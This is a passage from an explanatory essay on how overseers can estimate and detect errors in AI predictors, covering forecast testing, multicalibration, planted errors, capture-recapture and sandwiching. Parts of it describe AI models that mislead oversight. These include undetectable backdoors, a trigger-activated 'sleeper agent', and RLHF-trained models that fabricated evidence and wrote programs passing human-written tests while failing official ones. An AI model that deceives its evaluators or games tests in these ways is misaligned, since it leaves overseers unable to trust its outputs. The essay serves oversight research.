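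A cleverer construction probably can't avoid this kind of growth. Dwork and colleagues prove this on the assumption that there is no fast way to count the groups of *k* people in a network who all know one another, a problem that seems to get much harder as *k* rises. In the population they describe, some outcomes depend on the count for small groups and others on the count for larger ones. An observer that could never count groups of ten unaided can work out the count using the predictor's answers about groups of nine, and then check the outcome against it. A predictor therefore has to solve the hardest of these counting problems to pass the observers' checks, even though every observer is fast.

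The paper presents this as a scientific argument for letting auditors run the risk-scoring programs that courts use on inputs the auditors choose, instead of showing them only past predictions. The argument also applies to overseeing an AI system. With the same computing power, an overseer who chooses the inputs can run much stronger tests than one who only reads past outputs, so finding no errors is better evidence that the system is reliable.

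None of the four levels gives the observer any new facts about the patients. Dwork and colleagues note that a person's genome identifies them uniquely (identical twins aside) but doesn't determine whether they will repay a loan. A predictor that has only genomes may satisfy every observer that also has only genomes, then fail once someone adds bank statements to the file. The tenth barrel in Yudkowsky's example is such a case, since looking inside takes no computing power. Dwork and colleagues suggest that the builder then resume the audits with the richer files, starting from the current predictor.

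*Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) proves that for any yes-or-no function, however complicated, there is a predictor of some size *s* that satisfies every observer of size up to *s*¹⁰⁰, with a tolerance of 0.1. At least three earlier published arguments had appeared to show that an observer much larger than the predictor must be able to find something wrong with it. The proof keeps raising the strength of the observers as the predictor grows. Each time an observer finds an error, correcting it brings the predictor closer to the truth by at least a minimum amount, so this can happen only a limited number of times. When the corrections stop, the predictor satisfies observers far larger than itself.

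The builder cannot choose *s* in advance, because it depends on the function. The theorem guarantees only that *s* lies between *n* and *n* to the power 10³⁰⁰, where *n* is the length of the input, so it is not a practical way to build a predictor. According to *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025), which supersedes the earlier paper, such predictors were already implicit in the 2020 construction for observers with access to the code. The result still matters in principle, because even a much stronger auditor might find nothing wrong with a predictor that is far from the truth.

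### Anticipating losses

Sample access is closely related to *multicalibration*, a condition from research on algorithmic fairness. A predictor is *calibrated* if, among the patients to whom it gives a 70% chance, about 70% survive, and likewise for every other figure. It is multicalibrated if this also holds within each of a long list of groups, such as women over sixty or patients at one hospital. Dwork and colleagues show that a predictor satisfies observers with sample access if and only if it is multicalibrated, provided that the list of groups matches the class of observers. Weak observers correspond to groups that are easy to pick out. For observers with no access to predictions, the corresponding condition is *multi-accuracy*, which requires only that the average prediction in each group be about right.

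Multicalibration also affects whether an observer can anticipate a predictor's errors. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) studies observers that try to forecast how badly a predictor will do on each case. Each prediction already implies such a forecast. Suppose a predictor gives some patients an 80% chance of survival, and we score it by the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. The implied average loss is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If only 60% of these patients survive, the actual average loss is 0.28. An observer who can identify these patients and forecast 0.28 has found a group in which the predictor is badly calibrated.

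Gollakota and colleagues prove that an observer can forecast a predictor's losses better than the predictor's own estimates do only if the observer has found a failure of multicalibration, and that most such failures make a better forecast possible. In their experiments, a trained loss forecaster had a larger advantage when the predictor it monitored had a higher multicalibration error. They therefore recommend training a loss forecaster as a practical way to audit a predictor.

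The method cannot detect errors in predictions of 50%. A predictor that always answers 50% has a squared loss of exactly 0.25 whatever the outcome, so nobody can improve on its own estimate of its loss. Even an observer who knew that every patient would survive, and so knew the direction of every error, could not estimate the size of the errors any better. Gollakota and colleagues suggest auditing with several measures of loss that miss errors at different predicted probabilities.

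They also distinguish observers that have only the predictor's output from those that also have its input, its internal computations or outside information. Access to the internal computations matters less as the observer's computing power grows, since a strong enough observer can reproduce them from the input. But more computing power can't make up for missing outside information. A hospital with little computing power may be able to anticipate an X-ray model's errors because it has patient histories that the model lacks.

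### Forecasters who know nothing

An overseer can often judge a predictor only by its track record. The theory of forecast testing studies whether a good record can distinguish an expert from a charlatan. In this theory, the sequence of outcomes may follow any pattern, unlike outcomes in a patient population.

A very weak test might require the average forecast of rain to match the proportion of rainy days. A forecaster with no skill can pass it by tracking the number of rainy days so far minus the sum of the forecasts so far, and announcing 100% when the difference is positive and 0% otherwise. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2018) show in *Defensive Forecasting* that a rule of this kind keeps the difference between −1 and 1 whatever the weather. After 1,000 days, the average forecast is therefore within a tenth of a percentage point of the proportion of rainy days.

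Calibration is a harder test, because it compares forecasts with outcomes separately for each probability announced. No fixed rule can pass it on every possible sequence. If it always rained when the forecast was below 50% and never rained otherwise, every forecast below 50% would be too low and every other forecast too high. But Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a charlatan can pass by choosing forecasts partly at random. According to *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009), the charlatan's forecasts will almost certainly become calibrated in the long run on every possible sequence of outcomes.

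Alvaro Sandroni extended this in 2003 to every test that reaches a verdict after a finite number of days. If such a test gives an expert who knows the real probabilities at least a 95% chance of passing, then some randomised strategy has at least a 95% chance of passing on every sequence, without any knowledge of the weather. The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. A forecaster who knew nature's probabilities could pass by reporting them, whatever they were. The minimax theorem then implies that a single random mixture of strategies does equally well against all of nature's choices.

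Olszewski and Sandroni apply this to a tester, Alice, who wants to hire an expert, Bob. She gives him a reward worth *u* for accepting and imposes a larger penalty, worth *d*, if he fails her test. She hopes that only an informed Bob will accept. But if an uninformed Bob can pass with probability 95%, he expects to gain at least *u* − 0.05*d*, which is positive unless the penalty is at least twenty times the reward. Before she collects any data, Alice also knows that Bob will probably pass, so she learns almost nothing when he does.

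### Tests that a charlatan cannot be sure of passing

Some tests fall outside Sandroni's theorem, but they require more information from the forecaster. Olszewski and Sandroni construct one that a true expert passes with probability one and that no random strategy passes on every sequence. To take it, Bob must hand over his whole theory, including the forecasts he would have made after weather that never happened. Their earlier *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (2008) argued that a test this strong has to use predictions contingent on data that nobody has yet observed. This resembles moving from sample access to oracle access, which lets the medical board ask about patients who never came in.

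The guarantee is also limited. Each of Bob's strategies will fail on some sequences, but the weather may not follow any of them. Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge that for any finite list of ways the weather might work, Bob can find a strategy that will almost certainly pass under all of them.

Other tests rely on assumptions about the world or the expert. In *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009), Alice compares Bob's forecasts with her own beliefs, which she updates as data arrive. Her test will probably separate experts from charlatans, but it rejects a real expert when she would soon have learned the true probabilities on her own. In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2012), Bob must name a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. This works only for processes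 that someone can learn in that way. *Redeeming Falsifiability?* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023, revised January 2026) argues that a tester can separate experts from charlatans if a real expert can gather more information.

Stronger assumptions and more data sometimes help only in combination. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) considers processes in which the order of the outcomes carries no information, such as repeated tosses of one coin with an unknown bias. Alice sees only the forecasts Bob actually makes, not his whole theory. A charlatan can pass any finite test of this kind that real experts are likely to pass, even though Alice can estimate the bias as accurately as she likes. If the process can be anything and she still sees only the forecasts, an infinite sequence doesn't help her either. With both the restriction on the process and infinite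 data, Sandroni and Shmaya construct a test that no charlatan can be sure of passing.

Computational limits help the tester more. Sandroni proved that the charlatan's strategy exists but did not show how to find it, and Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, show that it may be impossible to carry out in practice. One of their tests reads the sequence of outcomes as a code for a large number followed by its prime factors. It fails a forecaster only if the correct factors appear and the forecaster had given them a probability below, say, 5%. An expert who knows the true probabilities fails less than 5% of the time. But a charlatan who can pass on every sequence must always give the correct factors at least a 5% chance, so anyone could factor the number by drawing about twenty guesses from those forecasts. Many encryption schemes rely on nobody being able to factor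 large numbers quickly.

Fortnow and Vohra also prove that no forecaster is guaranteed to pass every test more complex than itself. Each day, the tester simulates the forecaster and picks an outcome that the forecaster gives a probability of at most 50%. The forecaster therefore gives the full sequence of these outcomes a negligible probability, and it fails the test if that sequence occurs. The tester needs enough compute to run the forecaster and do some further work, so this is an argument for giving overseers more compute than the systems they check.

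The advantage disappears if nature is also computationally limited. *Can theories be tested?* (Chung, Lui and Pass, 2013) proves that if a polynomial-time algorithm generates the outcomes, then a completely uninformed polynomial-time forecaster can pass any polynomial-time test that experts reliably pass. Fortnow and Vohra's charlatan, by contrast, must handle every possible sequence, including those that contain the answers to very hard problems. Overseers of real systems probably can't rely on encountering such sequences.

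### Comparing two forecasters

Alice's task is much easier if she has two forecasters and only wants to know which is better informed, because she can compare the probabilities each gave to what actually happened. In *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) multiply together each forecaster's probabilities for the observed outcomes. If the products are *f* and *g*, the first forecaster's score is *f*/(*f* + *g*). They prove that this is essentially the only score that treats the two forecasters alike, does not favour the worse-informed one by mistake, and gives a better-informed one a real chance of winning.

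*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a test that compares their forecasts can identify that expert within a fixed time, to any desired degree of confidence, unless the other's forecasts are nearly as good. The test needs no prior knowledge of the process and no forecasts about things that never happened. The minimax argument fails here because an uninformed expert must compete with one who knows the true probabilities, and a strategy that is merely safe against all possibilities will lose.

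*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) instead checks whether each forecaster is calibrated given what the others said. For example, if one forecaster announces 70% and another 20% on the same set of days, at least one must be badly wrong about those days as a whole. A true expert always passes, and a charlatan tested alongside one fails in all but a small set of possible worlds. Even when no true expert is present, several charlatans cannot guarantee that they will all pass a similar test, but that test fails some true experts.

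Comparing two predictors cannot show that the winner is good. In Kavaler and Smorodinsky's example, a fair coin decides whether it rains, and one forecaster always says 60% while the other always says 10%. If it rains on five days out of ten, multiplying the probabilities each gave to what happened yields 0.24⁵ for the first and 0.09⁵ for the second. The first product is about 135 times the second, so the forecaster who says 60% gets a score of over 99% despite being wrong every day. Two predictors may also be wrong in the same way, for example if both had seen only nine barrels of red balls. The same limits apply to debate, in which two AI systems compete to convince a judge.

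### Traders and planted flaws

The stock market analogy for epistemic efficiency depends on traders who profit from errors. Vovk and his co-authors build a forecaster around such a trader, called Skeptic. Each day Skeptic announces how much he would bet on rain at every possible forecast *p*, with a negative number for a bet against rain. The forecaster then announces a *p* at which Skeptic would bet nothing, if there is one. If Skeptic would bet on rain at every *p*, the forecaster says 100%, and if he would bet against rain at every *p*, it says 0%. Skeptic therefore never makes money, whether or not it rains.

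This works as long as Skeptic's bets change continuously with the forecast, because they can't then go from positive to negative without passing through zero. Suppose Skeptic bets on rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and against it whenever it is above, with the bets shrinking to zero as the forecast approaches 50%. The forecaster can then announce 50% every day and learn nothing about rain. A more demanding Skeptic, who looks for errors at every level of forecast, makes the forecaster more useful. When Vovk and colleagues tested one such forecaster on 1,000 random bits followed by 1,000 zeros, its forecasts fell fairly quickly after the change.

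In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied a similar idea to beliefs about mathematics. They treat a reasoner's probability for an unproven statement as the price of a contract that pays one dollar if the statement is true. Their *logical induction criterion* requires that no efficiently computable trader can exploit these prices by making unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss. They found an algorithm that meets the criterion, but it is far too slow to use. The criterion allows the reasoner to make mistakes, even foolish ones, as long as no efficient trader can keep profiting from them forever. It does not rule out exploitation by traders with more computing power.

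Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a model can plant certain flaws in it that no efficient observer can detect. The person who planted the flaw can anticipate errors that every other efficient observer will miss. The theorem covers deliberate flaws, and we can't infer from it how often training produces equally well-hidden ones by accident.

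### Applying the theorems to AI systems

Outcome indistinguishability requires a predictor to satisfy every observer in a class, but an overseer who checks it and finds no errors is only one observer. The simplest audit that Dwork and colleagues describe tries every observer in turn. The number of possible observers grows exponentially with their size, so nobody can do this for a class large enough to include human experts. Developers can search part of the class, for example by training a loss forecaster, but if that search finds no error, another observer of the same size might still find one.

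Most of the theorems also concern yes-or-no outcomes, while many AI systems produce text. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) gives a version of multicalibration for outcomes that are ℓ bits long. One term in its bound on the predictor's size is roughly 1/*ε* to the power 2^ℓ + 1. For ten bits, or 1,024 possible outcomes, the exponent is 1,025. Better constructions may exist, but the survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) lists efficient and meaningful definitions for many-valued outcomes and for generative models among the open questions. Much of the recent work has other aims. For instance, *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (2026) uses calibration and multi-accuracy in a proof about functions that are hard to compute.

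Outcome indistinguishability also assumes that cases come at random from a fixed population. The SmartVault's search procedure breaks this assumption, so a predictor could be indistinguishable from the truth on randomly chosen plans and wrong about most of the plans the system carries out.

Finally, the observer needs real outcomes to compare with the simulated ones. A hospital eventually finds out who survived. But when a predictor estimates human judgements, as in the SmartVault, the outcomes on record are usually those judgements, including the mistaken ones. If the predictor predicts them all correctly, even an observer with unlimited computing power could not fault it from the record alone.

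## Measuring how many errors an overseer misses

An overseer who has found no errors still needs a separate estimate of their detection rate, *d*, because the probability of finding none depends only on the product of *d* and the error rate. To estimate *d*, someone has to set up a check where they know the number of errors or can infer it from the pattern of what reviewers find.

### Planted errors

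An experimenter can secretly add errors to a set of outputs and give the set to the overseer to check. If the overseer finds 10 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate is about 20%. Suppose they also find 4 real errors that the experimenter did not plant. If the overseer notices real errors at the same rate as planted ones, those 4 are about 20% of the real errors, so the set contained about 20 and the overseer missed about 16.

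The estimate of *d* is just as useful when the overseer finds no real errors. In the earlier example, a predictor was equally likely to be reliable (an error in 1 item in 1,000) or unreliable (1 in 20). If an overseer with *d* = 0.2 checks 200 items and finds no errors, the probability that the predictor is reliable rises from 50% to about 88%.

However, fifty planted errors give only a rough estimate of *d*. If the overseer finds 10 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 34%. Four real findings could then mean anywhere from 12 to 40 errors, even before allowing for luck in finding exactly four, and the 88% could be anywhere from 73% to 97%. If the overseer finds 100 of 500 planted errors, the interval narrows to about 17% to 24%.

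The set should also contain many correct items, since someone who objects to everything will find every planted error. The overseer should not be able to tell the test from ordinary work, because people who expect planted errors may look harder than usual.

An experimenter can plant an error only if they know the right answer. For a predictor of human judgements, they could take cases that a panel has discussed at length and agreed on, and reverse the predicted verdict. The SmartVault's owner could pay somebody to swap the diamond and doctor the footage, then see whether the people watching it notice.

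Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, planted errors to test a checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5. The checker looks for objective mistakes in AI papers, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables. The team made three copies of each of five papers its members had helped write, then put six mistakes into every copy, 90 in all. Some were simple miscalculations, while others took advanced mathematics to spot. Over three runs, the checker found an average of 60% of all the mistakes, including 67% of the mathematical ones and 54% of the wrong cross-references.

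The team also ran the checker on 2,500 papers that had passed peer review at two leading AI conferences and a journal. It flagged an average of 4.66 possible mistakes per paper. People examined 316 flags from 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 (83%). If that rate and the checker's 60% detection rate both hold for the whole collection, the true average is about 4.66 × 0.83 / 0.60, or 6.5 mistakes per paper. This estimate is rough because the checker had marked at least one mistake as potentially serious in each of the 60 papers, and its flags may have been more or less accurate in the others.

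Most of the mistakes were minor, but one paper overstated the size of a dataset a hundredfold, and another had a flawed step in a proof. Peer review had let all the confirmed mistakes through. We can't calculate the reviewers' detection rate from this, because Bianchi and colleagues examined only published versions, and the reviewers may have caught many other mistakes before publication. Reviewers also have other work to do besides checking every formula.

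The main weakness of planted errors is that real ones may be subtler. Suppose the overseer in the first example notices 20% of planted errors but only 5% of real ones. The 4 real errors they found would then suggest a total of about 80, not 20. An experimenter can also plant only errors they have thought of, and if they have the same training as the overseer, the test will lack the errors that neither would think of.

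Automated detectors can fail in the same way. Researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained a "sleeper agent", a model that writes flawed programs when a trigger appears in its instructions. A detector that read the model's internal activity could tell flawed programs from sound ones almost perfectly, scoring 99.3% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried a similar detector on a model whose flaws nobody had planted, where it did little better than guessing. This may be because a model that writes bad code on cue has some internal sign that it is doing so, which a model that is simply wrong may lack. Whatever the reason, an estimate of *d* from the sleeper agent would have been badly wrong for the other model.

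### Comparing two reviewers

Two reviewers can estimate how many errors they missed, without anyone planting errors, by checking the same set separately. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 20, which suggests that they notice about half of all errors. Their own 15 findings are then about half of the total, so the total is about 30. In general, the estimate is

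(first reviewer's findings × second reviewer's findings) / findings in common

or 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The two lists contain 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors, so about 5 remain unfound.

Now suppose the set contains 30 more errors that neither reviewer could ever notice. The reviewers still find 20 and 15, with 10 in common, so the estimate is still 30. But the true total is 60, and 35 errors remain unfound. Nothing in the two lists could reveal this, and a third reviewer with the same blind spot wouldn't help.

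The estimate can also be far too low when some errors are harder to notice than others. For example, 100 errors might include 20 obvious ones and 80 subtle ones. If each reviewer notices an obvious error 90% of the time and a subtle one 10% of the time, each will find about 26, with about 17 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 40. The reviewers have found 35 different errors between them, so they would conclude that about 5 remain, when the real number is 65.

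The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on formulas and the other on tables, their lists will hardly overlap. If they find 20 and 15 errors with only 2 in common, the estimate is 20 × 15 / 2 = 150 errors. False alarms also raise the estimate, because two reviewers rarely make the same mistaken objection, so somebody should check the findings before counting them.

The method also fails if neither reviewer finds any errors, because the formula becomes 0 × 0 / 0, which is undefined. In that case, the experimenter can't estimate *d* without having planted errors. Planted errors can also show whether the two reviewers tend to miss the same things. If each finds half of the planted errors, independent reviewers would have about a quarter of them in common, and a much larger overlap would suggest that they tend to miss the same ones.

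An audit by OpenAI shows how two reviews can miss the same errors. SWE-bench Pro is a widely used test of AI coding ability in which a model has to change a piece of software so that it passes a set of hidden tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks. Separately, experienced software engineers examined the same 286 tasks, with five engineers on each, and found 249 broken. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so both would have missed any broken tasks among them.

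Comparing these two lists would not give a sound estimate of the number of broken tasks, because both groups chose from the same 286 tasks and neither looked at the other 445. The groups must have agreed on between 163 and 200 tasks, so the formula gives an estimate between 249 and 306, which is close to what the reviewers found. But if the filter had missed 100 broken tasks, both lists, and therefore the estimate, would be exactly the same.

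An audit of the whole set would avoid this problem. In the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a participant who had audited every task estimated that 15–24% could not be solved. This is lower than OpenAI's figure, but OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests were so lax that an incomplete solution could pass, so the comparison does not show that the filter missed few flawed tasks.

### Giving the overseer more time or tools

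Another approach is to give the same overseer more of some resource, such as time, and see whether they find more errors. If an overseer finds no errors in an hour but five in a day, the predictor had errors that the overseer could not find in an hour. This method works even when the overseer found no errors at first.

How quickly new findings decline can also suggest how many errors remain. Suppose an overseer checks the same set of predictions several times with equal effort and finds 20 errors on the first pass, 10 new ones on the second and 5 on the third. If they find half of the remaining errors each time, the set had about 40 errors at the start, and about 5 remain after the third pass.

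The number of errors an overseer finds may level off because more of the same effort cannot reveal those that remain. For example, watching the SmartVault's footage for ten hours instead of one will not expose a good fake diamond. A levelling-off is therefore evidence only about the resource that the experimenter varied. To test for other limitations, the experimenter would also have to vary the overseer's tools, access and knowledge.

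The history of FrontierMath shows how far the number of known errors can rise. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test AI models. More than 60 mathematicians contributed problems, and other experts reviewed each one. Epoch then had a random sample reviewed again, and about 1 problem in 20 needed correcting. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), who reported this in *FrontierMath*, considered the rate similar to those of other major tests.

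In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid but wanted people to check them before it published new scores. It released the corrected set on 12 June. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the revision addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. The error rate was no higher among the hardest problems, where Epoch corrected or removed 19 of 50.

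The revision began with AI-assisted checking and people reviewed the results, but the published counts don't show how much of the rise in errors found came from AI and how much from extra human effort. If the problems and standards had been the same in 2024, the second reviewers would have noticed a fault in only about one in eight faulty problems. The real detection rate may have been higher, because the collection grew after 2024 and the later review may have applied a stricter standard. Even so, the 2024 reviewers were highly qualified experts, and a sample that suggested a 5% error rate was a poor guide to what a more thorough search would find.

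A group of 49 mathematicians compiled a similar collection in 2026, with 100 research-level questions. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) shows that tools and repeated attempts can matter as much as a stronger checker. The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol answered 90 questions correctly when it could run code but only 68 when it couldn't. Without code, it used up its budget on repeated web searches.

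In September 2026, nine configurations of recent models each tried every question once, and four questions went unsolved. Weaker models had solved two of those four in May, with 20 attempts per question. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 19 questions in at most 3 of its 20 attempts. An auditor that checked an answer by trying such a question once would usually fail to solve it. But if each attempt has a 15% chance of success, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds.

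The auditor would still have to recognise which of its 20 answers was right. The Leipzig experimenters could compare answers with the mathematicians' own. An overseer checking a predictor on new questions has no such answers, so repeated attempts would help less.

### Sandwiching

Sandwiching needs a task on which the predictor does better than ordinary overseers but worse than experts. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the SmartVault report, proposed the idea in 2021. Ordinary overseers judge the predictor's outputs with whatever time and help the experimenter allows. The experts, who know the answers, take no part until the end, when they grade the overseers' verdicts. The overseers' detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that they rejected.

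This method avoids the main weaknesses of the others. The errors are the predictor's own, so nobody has to guess what they would look like. The count also includes errors that the experts can notice but no ordinary overseer could. For a predictor of human judgements, the experts might be the same people after long deliberation, as in the test Christiano suggested.

The study by Wen and colleagues comes close to this design, although its reference answers came from people working without a time limit rather than from specialists. It used two small models from 2023, one that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and one that wrote programs. The team trained both further by reinforcement learning, using a reward that imitated human approval. Then 35 readers recruited online and 10 students of computing or electronics judged outputs from before and after this training,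 without knowing which were which.

The readers had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right, with the passage in front of them. The programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Each group judged outputs for 250 questions or problems. Three to five people without a time limit had already determined the right answers to the questions about the passages. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests that came with the problem, 34 on average.

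The team reported how often people accepted a wrong output. Subtracting that from 100% gives the detection rate:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs noticed before training | Wrong outputs noticed after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, rewarded by a model of people judging such arguments | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Passages, rewarded by a model of general chatbot preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% |
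| Programs, rewarded for passing the two simplest tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

These figures cover only the questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't simply reflect a change in which questions it failed. A coin toss would have caught half the wrong answers, so after training the readers did worse than chance. Human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs, so a lack of effort does not explain the drop.

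The trained model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers and contradicted itself less. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the programmers wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the programmer's tests but only 27% of the official ones, while the program from before training passed 58% of the official ones. When the team rewarded correctness instead, wrong outputs misled people far less often.

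Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the training produced much of this effect. The software cut each passage so severely that in about 86–88% of cases the model did not have enough information to find the answer. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding plausible. The model being trained could therefore learn to be persuasive even though it had no way to learn to be right.

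They reran the training in one setting, passages with the general reward, and first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. When they used a newer model and gave both it and the reward model the full passage, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on more than the missing text.

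Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They wrote that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs short, and that many companies with fewer resources than the leading laboratories may have the same problem. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text.

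The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training has this effect, at least for the passages. Chandna and colleagues did not retest the programs, where the software cut about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect there. They also accept that training on human approval can reward misleading people, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback. They did not repeat the experiment with human judges, so the original measurements still describe those particular models. The same people, given the same time and passages, detected errors at very different rates for two versions of one model.

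An overseer who reuses an old estimate of *d* will underestimate the total number of errors if their detection rate has since fallen. Suppose they find 10 errors and assume that they notice 59%, as the readers did before training in the first setting. They will estimate a total of about 17, but if they now notice only 35%, the right estimate is about 29.

Later work suggests that the broader concern extends beyond those models. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%. It also made the model use more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. The study measured how often such language appeared but not how often people detected it, so we can't use it to determine how *d* changed.

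The detection rate also depends on what the overseer sees alongside an answer. In the user study *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged more AI answers to be correct when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. "False trust", the share of wrong answers among those people judged correct, was highest when people saw only the case for an answer and lowest when they saw the case for and against it.

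False trust depends on both the share of errors people miss and how often the model is wrong. If people accept every correct answer and notice half of the wrong ones, false trust is about 5% for a model that is wrong 10% of the time and 33% for one that is wrong half the time. Calculating *d* therefore requires dividing the missed errors by all the errors, not by all the accepted answers.

Sandwiching can also test whether overseers can anticipate errors, not just recognise them. Before seeing the right answers, the overseer writes down how far and in which direction they expect each estimate to miss. The experimenter then corrects the estimates accordingly. If the corrected estimates are closer to the truth on new questions, the overseer could exploit the predictor. The accountant who could not fault any single cost estimate would do well on this test.

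Sandwiching requires experts who are better than the predictor, and for the most capable systems there may be none. Without them, an experimenter can measure *d* only on easier questions and hope it is similar on hard ones. But *d* may fall to zero on the hard questions, as it does when the SmartVault's footage fools everyone who watches it.

### Errors in the reference answers

Experts make mistakes too, so when a predictor disagrees with the reference answer, the error may be the overseer's. Suppose a predictor is wrong on 2% of questions and the reference answers are wrong on 5%, independently. The two will disagree on about 7% of questions, and the predictor will be right in about 70% of those disagreements. An overseer who trusted the reference answers would estimate the predictor's error rate at more than three times its true value.

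Contributors to the Leipzig collection could see one another's questions and solutions, and their discussions led to corrections, some of them for major errors. An AI review then flagged 16 possible problems. After consulting the contributors, the organisers revised 12 questions and removed 3. Comparing the remaining answers with those of AI models led the contributors to correct 4 more. In 3 cases, they adopted GPT-5.5 Pro's answer. In the other, both they and the model had been wrong.

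With the corrected answers, GPT-5.5 Pro solved 88 of the 100 questions in at least one of three attempts. Without those three corrections, it would probably have had 15 apparent failures instead of 12, and about a fifth of those 15 would have been the mathematicians' own errors.

Faulty reference answers can also hide a predictor's errors. The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the whole set. Some broken tasks reject correct programs because the tests require details that the instructions never mention. Others accept incomplete programs because the tests check too little, so a model that passes one may have made an error that nobody noticed. The engineers judged that tests checking too little were the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks,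 compared with 4.1% for the AI agents.

Careful vetting had not prevented this. OpenAI released an earlier test, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024 to fix faults in its predecessor. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI withdrew that advice in July.

An auditor can reduce these problems by having someone decide each disagreement without knowing which answer came from the predictor. OpenAI took a related precaution by requiring its engineers to form their own view of each task before using the automated analysis as supporting evidence. In the study of published papers, people instead started from the mistakes that the checker had flagged. They may have confirmed some mistakes that were not real if the checker's explanations persuaded them the way one-sided explanations persuaded people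 in the false-trust experiment.

Reviewing only the disagreements also biases the predictor's score. Each correction in the predictor's favour raises the score, but when the predictor and the reference answer are wrong in the same way, nobody reviews the case and the mistake still counts as correct. To find these shared mistakes, the auditor has to recheck a random sample of cases where the two agree, using people or methods that had no part in producing either answer.

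## AI critics as the standard of comparison

Even when no experts are better than the predictor, an overseer can get help from another AI model. A *critic* is a model that points out possible flaws in an output and leaves the overseer to judge them. By this standard, a predictor would count as efficient only if a human working with a critic could not predict its errors.

The critic reads the question and the output, then writes a list of objections, often attaching each one to a quoted passage. The human checks each objection and accepts or rejects it. The pair has found an error only if the human accepts an objection that identifies it. Let *h* be the share of errors that the human notices unaided. Let *c* be the chance that the critic points out an error the human would have missed, and *a* the chance that the human then accepts the point. If the critic never distracts the human from errors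 they would have found alone, the detection rate of the pair is

*d* = *h* + (1 − *h*)*ca*

If a human notices 10% of errors, an AI critic points out 60% of the rest, and the human accepts half of those criticisms, the detection rate rises from 10% to 37%.

Critics can help because confirming a flaw is often easier than finding it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a story about an unusually quiet king. A summary places the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the setting is a video game. A hurried reader may miss the words "Minecraft Steve" at the end of the story, but someone who has read the critique can find them in seconds. The critique saves the reader time and attention, and it also provides some knowledge if the reader had never heard of Minecraft.

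A critic does not give the overseer better access to the facts. If it sees only the SmartVault's camera footage, it knows no more than the owner about what is behind the pedestal. It also does little to help with flaws the overseer cannot confirm. Suppose it objects that light passes through the diamond at the wrong angle in one frame, but the owner knows no optics. The theft goes unnoticed if the owner rejects the objection. If the owner accepts it on trust, the critic is now the real overseer and the only standard of comparison.

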